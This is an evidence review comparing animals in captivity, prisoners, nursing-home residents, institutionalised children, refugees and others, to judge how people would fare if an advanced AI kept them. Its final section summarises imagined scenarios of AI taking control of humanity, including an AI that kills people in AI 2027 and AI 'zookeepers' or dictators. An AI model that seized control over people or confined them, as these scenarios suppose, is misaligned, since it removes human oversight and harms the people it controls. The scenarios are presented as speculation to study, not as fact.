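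People also tend to walk less when they don't have to find food, whereas captive tigers may keep walking long distances even though their keepers feed them. Wood and colleagues estimate that over 95% of Hadza trips out of camp were for food, water or firewood. Hadza men took about 18,400 steps a day and women about 10,900. Among smartphone users in 111 countries, men averaged about 5,300 and women about 4,100. Phones miss some steps, but the difference is large.

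This is fairly good evidence that people have no strong need to walk long distances. It doesn't show that they would accept staying in one place, since many of those smartphone users also drive, take trains and go on holiday. If itinerant animals miss control or novelty rather than exercise, as Bandeli and colleagues suggest, people could miss the same things without showing it by pacing.

The Hadza also spend much of their time at home. For half the time their devices were recording, they were within 88 metres of their starting point, usually their own hearth. Olive baboons in Kenya cover almost the same distance a day, 10.6 kilometres, but none went further than 2.1 kilometres from where it started. The Hadza spent 17% of their recorded time beyond that distance, and one went 12.8 kilometres away.

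Suppose someone built a circular fence with a radius of 2.1 kilometres around a Hadza camp. It would enclose about 14 square kilometres, less than 1% of the area the residents use in a year, but they already spend 83% of their recorded time within that distance. Most of their day could continue as before, but they would lose nearly all their hunting grounds, their visits to other camps and the option of leaving. Neither the area lost nor the time affected is a good measure of how much this would matter to them.

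### Food, brains and company

People spend much less time eating than other primates do. *Phylogenetic rate shifts in feeding time during the evolution of Homo* (Organ, Nunn and colleagues, 2011) estimated that modern humans spend 4.7% of their daily activity feeding, when a primate of their size should spend about 48%. Cooking and other preparation make this possible by making food softer and easier to digest. On this measure, people should not develop the mouth-related problems of parrots and browsing animals, because they normally do little chewing that captivity could take away.

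Foragers work hard on their food before they eat it. To prepare piñon pine seeds, they pull down the green cones, roast them until they open, break out the seeds, crack the hulls and toss the seeds in a tray to remove the fragments. Some hunters also chase an animal for hours. Kelly mentions a Naskapi man in Canada who ran down six caribou in one day on snowshoes. Carnivore species that make long chases may pace more in captivity, though the evidence is thin. People who buy their food do almost none of this work, and many take up cooking, gardening or fishing for pleasure. That resembles contrafreeloading, in which animals work for food even when the same food is freely available, although people choose hobbies for many reasons.

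Relative brain size is a clearer warning sign. A human brain weighs about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms, roughly three times as much as a chimpanzee's, in a body of similar size. If large-brained parrots have more problems in cages because they need more to do, people should need a great deal to do. However, a human brain is much larger for its body than that of any parrot in the survey, and the trend among parrots may level off or reverse at larger relative brain sizes. People can also occupy themselves with books, games and conversation.

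Living alone is risky for social animals, and people normally live in groups. When Hadza women were 2 kilometres from camp, they had a 77% chance of being within 5 metres of a campmate. For men the chance was only 7%, because they mostly walked alone, but they returned to the same camp in the evening. The typical distance between two Hadza during the day was about 300 metres, compared with 23 metres between two baboons in the Kenyan troop. People who could never get away from each other would therefore also be living unnaturally, even if none of them were lonely.

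### Wide tastes and crowded cities

People have the traits that help species thrive in captivity to an unusual degree. Foragers live on Arctic coasts, in deserts and in rainforests, and eat anything from caribou to tubers. Farmers and traders have added thousands of other foods. More than half of all people now live in towns and cities, usually close to strangers. Few wild animals have adjusted to so many conditions, so a new diet, climate or building is unlikely to trouble most people for long.

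Much of this settlement was voluntary, which is stronger evidence that settled life suits people than survival alone. Foragers settled where food was reliable, and people still move to cities for work, company and services, though governments have also forced nomads to settle. City dwellers can also leave, at least in principle, so their adjustment to crowds and buildings is little evidence of how they would respond to confinement.

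The house sparrow shows that success in cities does not guarantee success in captivity. Flexibility is the trait on which humans are most extreme, but the animal evidence for it is the most indirect in the comparison.

### Did people domesticate themselves?

People may also have become tamer over time. According to the self-domestication hypothesis, natural selection reduced aggression in humans much as selective breeding reduced it in Belyaev's foxes. In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposes that groups of early humans repeatedly killed or drove out violent bullies, so that over many generations, people who controlled their tempers better left more descendants.

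Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, such as lashing out when provoked, from proactive aggression, which is planned. He argues that people have little reactive aggression compared with chimpanzees but a great deal of proactive aggression. *Comparative rates of violence in chimpanzees and humans* (Wrangham, Wilson and Muller, 2006) found that non-lethal physical attacks were at least a hundred times as frequent in chimpanzees as in a group of recently settled foragers, but that death rates from violence were similar in chimpanzees and traditional human societies. The comparison of attacks used only one human population, but the difference is so large that better data are unlikely to remove it.

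Other evidence comes from skulls and genes. *Craniofacial Feminization, Social Tolerance, and the Origins of Behavioral Modernity* (Cieri, Churchill and colleagues, 2014) reported that human faces became shorter and brow ridges smaller over roughly the last 80,000 years. Domestic animals often have shorter faces than their wild relatives. The gene BAZ1B influences cells involved in forming the face. *Dosage analysis of the 7q11.23 Williams region* (Zanella and colleagues, 2019) reported that modern humans differ from Neanderthals and other extinct humans in how the body regulates BAZ1B and other genes it affects.

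The anatomical evidence is open to the same objection as the fox experiment. If Lord's team is right that domestication does not reliably produce a common set of physical traits, a shorter face is poor evidence of selection for tameness. Softer, cooked food could also have made faces smaller, just as cat food may have changed the skulls of captive dunnarts. The genetic evidence relates more directly to the face than to temper. "Domestication" normally means that someone else controls the breeding, so critics can fairly object that the word adds little to saying that people evolved to be less aggressive.

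Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives mixed support to the idea that people would suit custody. Less reactive people should find it easier to live close together and follow rules. But in Wrangham's account, people became less reactive by joining forces against individuals who tried to dominate them. A population with that history might live peacefully together and still organise against a keeper.

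### Traits with no good animal comparison

A zoo-born animal may have no idea that life could be different. The 2016 comparison of 59 mammals, *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits*, ends with the question of whether such animals experience an enclosure as a small range or as a loss of choice. Most people would know that someone was keeping them, and because humans have language, even a child born in custody could hear about life outside. This knowledge should make custody harder for anyone who objects to it. It could also make custody easier to accept for someone who agreed with the keepers' reason, as many patients accept a quarantine.

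People also judge their lives against other people's. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) found that among Americans with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported being less happy. Unequal treatment in custody should therefore distress people even when everyone has enough. Equal treatment would remove part of the problem, but people could still compare themselves with those outside or with earlier generations.

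Planning decades ahead probably makes custody worse for people. Someone who wants to raise children, build a business or finish a long piece of research needs to know what the rules will be in twenty years, and a keeper who can change them at any time puts these plans at risk. Polar bears presumably don't worry about future rules. Planning would help only if the limits were stable or had a known end, because people can endure a bad year more easily when they know it will last only a year.

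People's clearest advantage is that they can say what they want. Veasey had to ask twelve experts what tigers need, and researchers spent twenty years working out why carnivores pace. People can report boredom or loneliness before it becomes visible, and can suggest a remedy. This helps only if the keepers act on what they hear. People may also hide what they think from someone who controls their food, and those who have known only custody may not ask for anything different.

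### How well the comparison holds up

A trend across species gives only rough predictions, even within the group it came from. The travel ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in carnivore pacing, which leaves √(1 − 0.63), or about 61%, of the original spread. Knowing the ratio for an unstudied carnivore would therefore narrow the uncertainty about its pacing by only about 39%. Relative brain size in parrots accounted for at most 26% of the variation in a problem behaviour, so knowing it would narrow the uncertainty by at most 14%. Predictions for a species from a different order are even less certain.

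The carnivore slope may also not apply to primates. According to *Self-control has a social role in primates*, a primate's range size determines how many food patches it can choose between. How far it travels each day depends largely on group size and how much food each patch holds. A low ratio of daily travel to range size could therefore result from a small group or rich patches, even if the species has no unusual tendency to relocate.

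Evidence from other primates is more relevant and partly supports the warnings, since Pomerantz's team linked large groups and wide ranging to stereotypic behaviour in zoos. Hair-pulling occurred in 75% of the study's 24 species and pacing in half, according to Faunalytics' *Reasons For Stereotypical Behavior In Zoo-Housed Primates*.

Chimpanzees, among our closest relatives, give more reason for concern. *How Abnormal Is the Behaviour of Captive, Zoo-Living Chimpanzees?* reports that all 40 animals studied across six zoo groups behaved abnormally in some way. About half rocked back and forth, and eight bit themselves. The most common abnormal behaviour, though, was eating faeces, and *Characterizing abnormal behavior in a large population of zoo-housed chimpanzees (2016)* cautions that some behaviours classed as abnormal have little proven connection with poor welfare. Chimpanzees also lack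 most of the human advantages, including language and tolerance of strangers.

Adding up the rows of the first table would not show whether people would do well in custody, because the traits differ in importance and can affect each other. A large brain may increase the need for stimulation and also make people better at finding it. Flexibility could help someone adjust in the first month but leave them bored in the tenth year. The animal evidence is strongest for ranging, but the human value is uncertain and it is unclear which measure to use. The evidence is weakest for flexibility, the trait in which people differ most from other species. The comparison is more useful for deciding what to look for in people than for predicting how many would do well.

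### Differences between people

A species average would also hide large differences between people. Hadza men cover more new ground in five days than women do in fifteen. The researchers think this is mainly because men mostly hunt and women mostly gather, and game is scarcer than plants and moves around. A man who gathered tubers might travel much as the women do. Distance also varies with age, and Hadza men walk furthest in their early thirties, at about 15 kilometres a day. So what someone is used to doing is probably a better guide to what they would miss than their sex or ancestry.

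The desire for control over one's own life may matter most. Lack of control is one of the leading explanations for pacing in itinerant carnivores, and people differ widely in how much they will let others decide for them. Custody might be restful for someone who likes routine and dislikes decisions, but unbearable for someone who runs their own farm.

Close relationships are probably next in importance. People who enter custody alone lose the relationships they would keep if family and friends came with them. The animal evidence on isolation is better than the evidence on group size. Temperament should also have an effect, as it seems to in newly caught pigeons.

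The effect of upbringing is harder to predict. Wild-reared animals tend to have stronger stress responses than captive-reared ones but pace less. By analogy, adults who had lived independently might protest more at first but cope better later. People raised in custody might seem content but have fewer skills for coping if conditions changed.

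## People who live in confinement or with everything provided

Many people have already lived with some of the losses that AI custody would bring. Prisoners, nursing-home residents and refugees in camps depend on others for food and shelter, and someone else decides much of what they may do. Studies of their health and mood provide more direct evidence about people than comparisons with other species do.

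Confinement usually takes away several things at once. Prisoners lose freedom of movement, everyday choices, most useful work and the company of family, so a study of prisoners can't easily show which loss harms them. Comparing groups that have lost only one or two of these helps to separate the effects.

| Group | Main losses | What they receive | Best available comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | Movement, choice, work, chosen company | Food, shelter, medical care | Death records inside and outside |
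| Nursing-home residents | Everyday choices | Full care | Small experiments |
| Children in Romanian institutions | A steady caregiver | Food, shelter, medical care | Random assignment to foster families |
| Refugees in a camp | Movement, legal work | Rations | Random assignment to a job or cash |
| People on a guaranteed income | None | Money | Random assignment |
| Herders who settle | A mobile life and its diet | Shops, services, wages | Herders who still move |
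| Monks, nuns and polar crews | Movement, privacy | Food, shelter, work, a shared purpose | The general population or similar volunteers |

Few people enter these situations by chance. Prisoners tend to be poorer and sicker than other people before they arrive, whereas polar stations reject applicants in poor health. Random assignment removes these differences, but nobody can randomly send people to prison, so the best evidence covers only some of the losses.

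### Death rates inside prison

Prisons keep people away from traffic, most guns and many drugs. Where these kill many people outside, prisoners could die less often than similar free people, just as zoo animals gain most when life in the wild is dangerous. Evelyn Patterson found that Black men in the United States had a lower death rate in prison than outside, while White men had a higher one, according to *Death and disappearance* (Sykes, Chavez and Strong, 2025). Sykes and his co-authors attribute the difference to shootings, car accidents and other dangers outside, and warn that the lower death rate does not mean prison is healthy.

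Those dangers can't explain a similar result for cancer. According to *Disparities in cancer prevalence, incidence, and mortality*, Black men in North Carolina's prisons died of cancer at 0.7 times the rate of Black men outside, and White men at 1.5 times the rate of White men outside. Better access to doctors may partly explain the lower rate among Black men in prison. But counting only deaths in prison can miss many cancer deaths that happen after release. Among people held in Georgia's prisons in 1991, 22% of the cancer deaths over the next 20 years happened during imprisonment.

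Prisons also add dangers. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality during and following incarceration in Brazil* reports 423 deaths a year per 100,000 men in closed prisons and 321 per 100,000 men outside, after adjusting for age. Prisoners were about twice as likely to die by violence or suicide and seven times as likely to die of tuberculosis. They were only a tenth as likely to die in transport accidents, but this reduction was too small to offset the increase in other deaths.

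As with elephants, the result depends on the comparison population. *Death by incarceration* covers deaths in Los Angeles County jails from 2011 to 2022. Their age-adjusted rate was 709 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 784 in California and 952 nationwide. By another calculation, though, the jails had 13% more deaths than expected from California's rates.

Both figures can be correct because they weight ages differently. The first adjusts the jails' rate to a standard population, which includes many old people, while the second uses the inmates' actual ages. The jails' rate is therefore probably worse than the rest of California's at the ages of most inmates. The first figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 494 to 925.

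Prison may save the most lives among people in the greatest danger outside. In an analysis of 169 people who injected drugs, *Gender differences in mortality and risk factors in a 13-year cohort study* linked each year in prison to a 90% lower risk of death. Because the sample was small, the true reduction could be as little as 40%. The same people may face an especially high risk when they get out and start using drugs again.

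Missing records may explain some of the low death rates. A US Senate subcommittee found at least 990 unreported deaths in custody in 2021, 341 of them in state prisons. Sykes and colleagues found that death rates in the prisons of 44 states fell between 2000 and 2014, so that men of 30 died at about the same rate as men in their early twenties had earlier. They credit reforms for some of the decline but question how much of the narrowing racial gap in death rates is real.

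### Death rates after release

Prison can protect people while they are inside and still shorten their lives. Patterson followed people released on parole in New York between 1989 and 1993. Each year in prison raised their odds of dying by 15.6% and reduced their life expectancy by about two years. If the effect compounds annually, five years in prison would roughly double the odds (1.156⁵ ≈ 2.06).

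People often quote this result without mentioning that the harm faded. *The association between drug use and mortality in a Norwegian prison cohort* notes that in Patterson's data, expected lifespan eventually returned to its level before prison. The loss of two years per year served therefore applies to people soon after release, and those who survive this period may lose much less. In Washington State, former prisoners' risk of death was more than twelve times that of other residents in the first two weeks after release, compared with 3.5 times over the whole study. Overdoses, homelessness and lost jobs are likely reasons, and they have more to do with an abrupt return to freedom than with confinement.

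*Association of Incarceration With Mortality by Race* (Bovell-Ammon, Xuan and colleagues, 2021) followed 7,974 Americans from 1979 to 2018. Black participants who had been in prison or jail had a 65% higher death rate than those who had not, but there was no such link among the other participants. Black men seem to gain the most protection while incarcerated and to do worst after release. This may be because they return to the same dangers with fewer resources, but people who go to prison may also have faced more danger to begin with.

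The same doubt applies to claims that prison speeds up ageing. In *Do people who experience incarceration age more quickly?*, people who had been in prison in Ontario had death rates typical of people 15 to 25 years older, depending on age and sex. But the study compared them with the general population, which has less poverty and addiction, whereas the zoo penguins were compared with similar wild birds.

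Comparing prisoners who were held in solitary confinement with those who weren't comes closer to measuring the effect of a single loss, because both groups were imprisoned. *Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* made this comparison, using time in restrictive housing, where prisoners are alone in a cell for most of the day.

| Time in restrictive housing | Death from any cause after release | Suicide after release |
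|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Up to 14 days | 1.17 (1.01 to 1.35) | 1.72 (1.01 to 2.94) |
| More than 14 days | 1.34 (1.15 to 1.56) | 1.81 (1.08 to 3.06) |

The figures are risks relative to people who had spent no time in isolation, with 95% confidence intervals. The researchers adjusted for total time in prison and convictions for violence, among other factors. But prisons isolate people because they fight, break rules or need protection, and these circumstances could also raise their risk of death later. The study supports the idea that isolation harms people, but it doesn't show how much of the extra risk isolation causes.

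### Choice in nursing homes

Nursing homes provide food, shelter and care, but residents often have little say in how they spend the day. The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested whether this lack of choice was harming residents of a home in Hamden, Connecticut, and reported the experiment in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976).

The administrator told fourth-floor residents that they were responsible for themselves. They could choose, for example, which night to see a film, and each could have a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, and nurses watered the plants. Three weeks later, 93% of fourth-floor residents had improved overall, while 71% of second-floor residents had got worse.

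Langer and Rodin returned 18 months later and found that 7 of 47 residents in the first group had died (15%), compared with 13 of 44 in the second (30%). They first reported this difference as clearly significant, but in 1978 they published a correction saying that they had miscalculated and the result was only marginal. An ordinary test on these numbers gives a p-value of about 0.09.

The design is a bigger problem than the arithmetic because Langer and Rodin assigned the treatments to floors, not to individual residents. The experiment therefore compares two floors, and a kinder nurse or a flu outbreak on one of them could produce the same result, however many people lived there. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%, so the residents' own reports come from about half of them.

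Another psychologist, Richard Schulz, published a better-designed experiment in the same year. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten. Residents in the first group chose when students visited them and for how long. The second group had the same number of visits, of the same length, and knew in advance when they would happen. The third group had the same visits without warning, and the fourth group had no visits.

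After two months, the people who chose when visitors came and those who were told when to expect them were healthier and more active than the others, with little difference between the two groups. Knowing the time of a visit seemed to help as much as choosing it. This matters for custody because a keeper could make people's lives predictable without giving them control. With ten people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed an extra benefit from choice.

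The visits ended with the study, and Schulz and his colleague Barbara Hanusa later checked on the residents. Those who had been able to choose or predict the visits had declined sharply, while the other two groups had stayed about the same. Losing control or a regular visitor may be worse than never having had either. In Langer and Rodin's experiment, nobody took away the residents' new responsibilities, which could explain why the benefits seemed to last.

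A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence and Self-Esteem*, gave 14 residents more control over their lives and told 14 others about the staff's commitment to caring for them. The first group gained self-esteem and felt more competent. This supports the original idea, but people who have just been told they are in charge may well describe themselves as more capable. These experiments are all too small to show whether choice lengthens life.

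### Infants without a steady caregiver

The evidence on early childhood is much stronger. At the start of this century, Romania still kept many abandoned children in institutions that provided food, shelter and medical care but had too few staff to give each child much attention. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project is the only randomised trial to compare such institutions with foster families.

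The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. They drew names from a hat to decide which 68 of the remaining 136 would go to foster families. The children averaged about 22 months old. Foster care hardly existed in Bucharest, so the team recruited 56 families. Social workers helped the families understand and respond to the children.

*A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) combines 7,088 test results and ratings collected up to the age of 18. Children assigned to foster care scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on IQ tests and were physically larger. They also had fewer psychological problems, especially in forming close relationships. Foster care had no clear effect on a measure of brain activity. The benefits of early childhood programmes often fade as children grow up, but these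 did not.

Humphreys, King and colleagues report in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation* that the foster-care group had an average IQ of 73 at age 18, and the other group 65. Young people from the same city who had never lived in an institution averaged 95. Part of the gap between them and the two institutional groups may come from poor nutrition or care before birth, since only the institutional groups were formed at random. Still, the foster children had spent less than two years in an institution on average, and sixteen years later they were far behind those who had never lived in one.

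In *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (July 2026), Hedrih described a newer analysis that found the difference in daily life too. At nearly 19, the foster-care group had the practical and social skills of a typical 15-year-old, while the other group had those of a typical 12-year-old.

The trial probably understates the harm of staying in an institution. The researchers compared the groups as first assigned, but the authorities could move children at any time, and by age 18 all but 13 of those assigned to ordinary care had gone to live with families. For most children, the trial therefore compared joining a family early with joining one later. In the foster care group, 37 of the 65 children with follow-up data had left their original foster family.

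Foster care changed many things, including schools and perhaps food, but relationships seem to be the main reason it helped. Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of early caregiving could account for 49% of the effect on IQ, and a child's secure attachment to a caregiver could account for 71%. The percentages overlap, so they can't be added. They are also less reliable than the main result, because the researchers assigned children to families but not to good or bad relationships.

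In one recent study, however, the foster-care group had larger waists and a higher body mass index at age 22 (Mens, Jopling and colleagues, 2026, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*). The researchers had expected foster care to lower the risk of heart disease and diabetes. Deprived children who suddenly get better care often grow very fast, which can raise these risks later. Good care may therefore need to include attention to diet, even when it succeeds in other ways.

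British families adopted other Romanian children after the government fell in 1989. *Do natural experiments have an important future* explains that the adoptees were not simply the healthiest children, because hardly any child had left the institutions before then. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while those who had stayed longer often had lasting problems.

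Unlike the Bucharest group, the adoptees mostly overcame their intellectual delays by adulthood, but their emotional and social difficulties often remained. Treatment can probably help with some of these. According to *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, adoptees who received therapy or special teaching as children improved more than the others, although this help was not assigned at random.

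PsychiatryOnline reports that Romania banned institutional care for children under two after the trial's first results and later extended the ban to children under seven. The findings show that food, safety and medical care are not enough for an infant, but they can't be applied directly to a well-staffed children's home because these institutions were unusually poor.

### Paid work in a refugee camp

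Adults may need something to do as well as company. About 780,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar for Bangladesh in late 2017, and most live in crowded camps near the coast. They receive rations but cannot legally take jobs, and checkpoints limit how far they can travel. Refugees in one study spent about eight hours of a typical day on activities such as napping or sitting idle.

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, used these camps to separate the effect of work from the effect of income. They randomly assigned 149 blocks, with five participants in each, to three groups for eight weeks.

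| Group | Blocks | Payment per week | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 83 | About 450 taka (US$5.30) | About three days of part-time work and a short survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka | A short survey |
| Control | 33 | 50 taka | A short survey |

The work, which took about two and a half hours a day, was to walk around the block four times and record on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. The researchers told participants that the information would make it easier for aid organisations to provide services. Everyone stayed in the camp, so confinement can't explain differences between the groups.

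Work raised the refugees' scores on an index of mental and social well-being by 0.21 standard deviations. Cash alone raised them by 0.06, too little to rule out chance, even though the payment was enough to at least double a refugee's usual weekly consumption. Depression was ten percentage points less common in the work group than in the control group. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which are harder to influence by trying to please the researchers.

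At the end, 69% were willing to work another week without pay. Of these, 77% preferred the unpaid work to an easy activity that paid 200 taka, so about half of all workers would give up money to keep working. They may have hoped the work would lead to a permanent job. To check this, the researchers gave some workers a certificate for future employers, but the certificate did not affect their well-being.

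The workers felt more valuable to their families, which may be the main reason the job helped. Contact with neighbours and the chance to serve the community seemed to matter less. The researchers could not test these explanations directly, because all the workers had the same job.

All the participants had been out of work for at least two weeks and were willing to take a job, so the results don't apply to people who would rather not work. Women could take part only if their husbands allowed it, and they made up 30% of the sample. In the 2021 version of the paper, men got most of the benefit. It is also unclear whether the effect would last for years or whether people would enjoy a task they knew an employer had invented to keep them busy.

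### Guaranteed income without confinement

The refugees were poor, confined and idle at the same time. Guaranteed-income trials show what happens when people receive money but can still work, move and choose who they live with.

In the largest recent American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 adults on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that those given $1,000 worked a little over an hour less per week than those given $50 and were two percentage points less likely to have a job. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that physical health did not improve, and that stress and mental distress fell in the first year but the improvement had disappeared by the second year.

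A German trial reported in 2025 gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group, but were more satisfied with their lives.

Most people in the two trials carried on much as before, and those who cut their hours did so by choice. Neither trial supports the fear that people stop coping when someone else meets part of their needs. But the payments were too small to replace a good salary, and everyone knew they would end after three years, so giving up a career was risky. No trial has yet met all of someone's needs for life. The American results also suggest that money alone may not make people happier for long.

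### Herders who settle

Studying herders who have settled can show whether mobile people suffer when they stop moving. The Turkana of north-western Kenya traditionally move through dry country with camels, cattle, sheep, goats and donkeys. *Socioeconomic status effects on health vary between rural and urban Turkana* reports that these herders get 70% to 80% of their calories from milk and other animal products. In recent decades, many Turkana have moved to towns and cities, where most people earn wages and buy their food.

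Turkana in the cities of central Kenya have more body fat, higher cholesterol and higher blood pressure than those in remote areas, according to *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*. The paper identifies physical surroundings as a major cause of such differences in both the Turkana and a second Indigenous group.

Giving up herding does not seem to worsen health by itself. *Urbanization and market integration have strong, nonlinear effects on cardiometabolic health in the Turkana* (Lea, Martins and colleagues, 2020) found that people who no longer herded but still lived in the countryside were about as healthy as herders. Health was clearly worse only in the cities, where diet, exercise and work change together. The people who moved there may also have differed from those who stayed.

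Settling can also worsen people's diets. Fratkin, Roth and Nathan (2004) compared children of the Rendille, another herding people of northern Kenya, in *Pastoral Sedentarization and Its Effects on Children's Diet, Health, and Growth*. Children in mobile communities drank more milk and were taller and heavier than children in settled ones. A keeper who supplied good food could presumably prevent this.

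These studies measured physical health, so they provide little evidence about whether people missed moving. They also don't cover confinement, since a Turkana in the city can usually leave. Their results are consistent with the evidence from the Hadza that people have no strong need to walk long distances, but they don't show how people respond when someone forbids them to leave.

### Monasteries and polar stations

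Some people accept strict limits on movement, privacy and choice. Monks and nuns do so for religious reasons, often for life, and crews at Antarctic stations do so for jobs that last about a year.

In *Causes of Male Excess Mortality* (2003), Marc Luy used the records of more than 11,000 monks and nuns in Bavaria from 1890 to 1995. The nuns lived about as long as other women, and the monks lived longer than other men. Luy mainly wanted to know why women outlive men, and concluded that much of the difference comes from how people live. His results also show that decades of routine, shared meals and obedience need not shorten life.

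Timio, Verdecchia and colleagues followed 144 nuns in a secluded order and 138 other women in Italy for 20 years (*Age and blood pressure changes*, 1988). The nuns' blood pressure hardly changed, while the other women's rose with age. The quiet life of the convent may be the reason, but nuns also differ from other women in having no children or paid jobs.

Religious orders usually test newcomers for years before they take final vows, and those who dislike the life can leave. The monks and nuns who remain have therefore been selected for suiting it, much as a zoo's third generation has been selected for calmness. Their long lives show that this kind of enclosure suits some people, but don't show how it would affect people who had no choice.

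In winter, ice and darkness can cut off an Antarctic station for months, and the crew can't leave. Many sleep badly, feel low or become irritable. However, Lawrence Palinkas (1986) found in *Health and performance of Antarctic winter-over personnel* that US Navy men who had spent a winter there had fewer hospital admissions in later years than men who had qualified for the posting but served elsewhere. Because both groups had passed the same screening, good initial health is unlikely to explain the difference.

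A polar winter may still affect the brain. Stahn, Gunga and colleagues (2019), in *Brain Changes in Response to Long Antarctic Expeditions*, scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German station. Part of the hippocampus, a region that also shrank in captive chickadees, lost about 7% of its volume compared with a control group. Nine people are too few for firm conclusions, and the cause could be monotony, isolation or lack of sunlight.

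Polar crews lose almost all freedom of movement for part of the year, but they keep useful work, have companions and know when they will go home. Most cope well. This suggests that people can bear limits on movement for months if they have agreed to them and their other losses are small.

### Which losses do most harm

The evidence of harm is strongest for losing a steady caregiver in early childhood. The Bucharest trial randomly assigned children in institutions to foster care or continued institutional care. The harm lasted into adulthood, and later family life only partly repaired it. Supplying an infant's material needs would not make up for this loss.

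Among adults, the best-supported cause of harm is the loss of useful work, although the evidence comes mainly from one eight-week trial. The guaranteed-income trials don't contradict this, because their participants could still take a job. People seem to be harmed by having no useful role open to them, rather than by receiving money they haven't earned.

Loss of choice probably matters too, but the experiments are small, and Schulz's results suggest that predictability may explain part of the benefit of having choice. His follow-up is a reason to be careful about giving people control and then taking it back. Most of the evidence here on adults who lose company comes from prisons, where isolated prisoners differ from others in ways that also affect survival.

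The effect of limits on movement alone is unknown. Prisoners lose nearly everything else too, and people in monasteries and polar stations have agreed to the limits. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to study people who kept their families, work and everyday choices but could not leave an area and had never agreed to stay. Quarantines and travel bans sometimes come close, but they usually end within weeks or months and also disrupt work and social life.

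## What the evidence implies for people in the care of advanced AI

Nobody has yet lived in AI custody, an arrangement in which advanced AI provides for people and sets the limits within which they live. Prisons, camps and zoos resemble it in some ways, but their keepers are all human. How an AI would treat people in its care depends a great deal on why it keeps them, and there are only scenarios for what its reasons might be.

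### Arrangements that writers have imagined

The best-known scenarios come from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose *Life 3.0* (2017) imagines a "zookeeper", an all-powerful AI that keeps some people for much the same reason that zoos keep pandas. They are entertaining, and keeping them takes almost none of its resources. The AI gives them food, safety and just enough enrichment to make them interesting to watch. Tegmark expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because the AI would put its own interests ahead of theirs, as today's zoos put human happiness ahead of the pandas'.

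*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes Max Tegmark's "benevolent dictator", an AI that openly runs society and enforces strict rules, but that most people approve of. The AI divides the Earth into sectors, and people choose between them. A reader's notes on Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (sive.rs) list a religious sector, a party sector and a traditional one where people grow their own food without any risk of famine. Rule-breakers go to a prison sector for retraining, unless the AI executes them at once.

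The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that let people feel in control of their future, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Tegmark matches each AI to a level of human need. The zookeeper provides only food and safety, the dictator aims for education and fun, and the protector god puts meaning and purpose first.

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed another model, in which developers give advanced AI something like a mother's instincts. He argued that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He said he didn't know how to build such instincts technically.

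The darkest of these scenarios is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the ending where AI companies keep racing each other, training leaves the AI with almost no concern for what people want. The AI eventually kills humanity, then keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in office-like rooms, read about what the AI is doing and happily approve of everything.

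An AI might also keep people because they are useful. *Living with AGI*, a forum post from March 2025, suggests that an AI could keep a small human population to act as caretakers in an emergency. A commenter replied that sealed machinery with many backups might be more robust and that people could be a liability.

None of these scenarios is evidence about what will happen. Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking what would happen next, a method that makes a story concrete but not necessarily likely. The scenarios are still useful here because they show how much depends on the keeper's purpose. An AI that wanted people to be agreeable would arrange their lives very differently from one that wanted them to flourish.

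### The case for a caring keeper

An optimist could argue that an AI that cared about people would look after them far better than zoos look after animals. This assumes that the AI wants people's lives to go well rather than merely to continue. Research on animals and prisoners can't show whether an AI will want this. If it doesn't, the argument fails, however capable the AI is.

The next premise is that a capable keeper that cares will find out what people need. Zoos and aquariums give this some support, because their marine mammals survived much better as care improved. But that took decades, and many animals died young before it did. An AI might learn much faster, although some harms take years to appear however clever the observer is. Researchers in Bucharest who studied children neglected early in life had to wait until they were nearly 19 to measure the effect on their practical skills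 as adults.

Diaries, novels and medical journals contain far more about human needs than zoos know about any other species, which is a reason for optimism. But written records can describe a problem long before anyone identifies the need behind it. Sailors described scurvy for centuries before chemists isolated vitamin C around 1930. An AI that had read every book available in 1700 would have found many accounts of the disease and a confusing list of cures.

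The AI can ask people what they lack, but infants can't say that they need a steady caregiver, which is the need best supported by the evidence.

If the first premise is true, the argument is a good reason to expect an AI to meet the needs that people recognise and can describe. It is weaker for needs nobody has identified, which have often caused trouble in zoos.

### Needs that keepers overlook

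Even zoo keepers who wanted their animals to do well have missed important needs. *Freedom and Animal Welfare* (Browning and Veit, 2021) mentions that zoos had problems keeping reindeer until they discovered the importance of moss in the animals' diet. Keepers of carnivores long planned enrichment around hunting, but how the animals move through their range turned out to predict pacing better than how they hunt.

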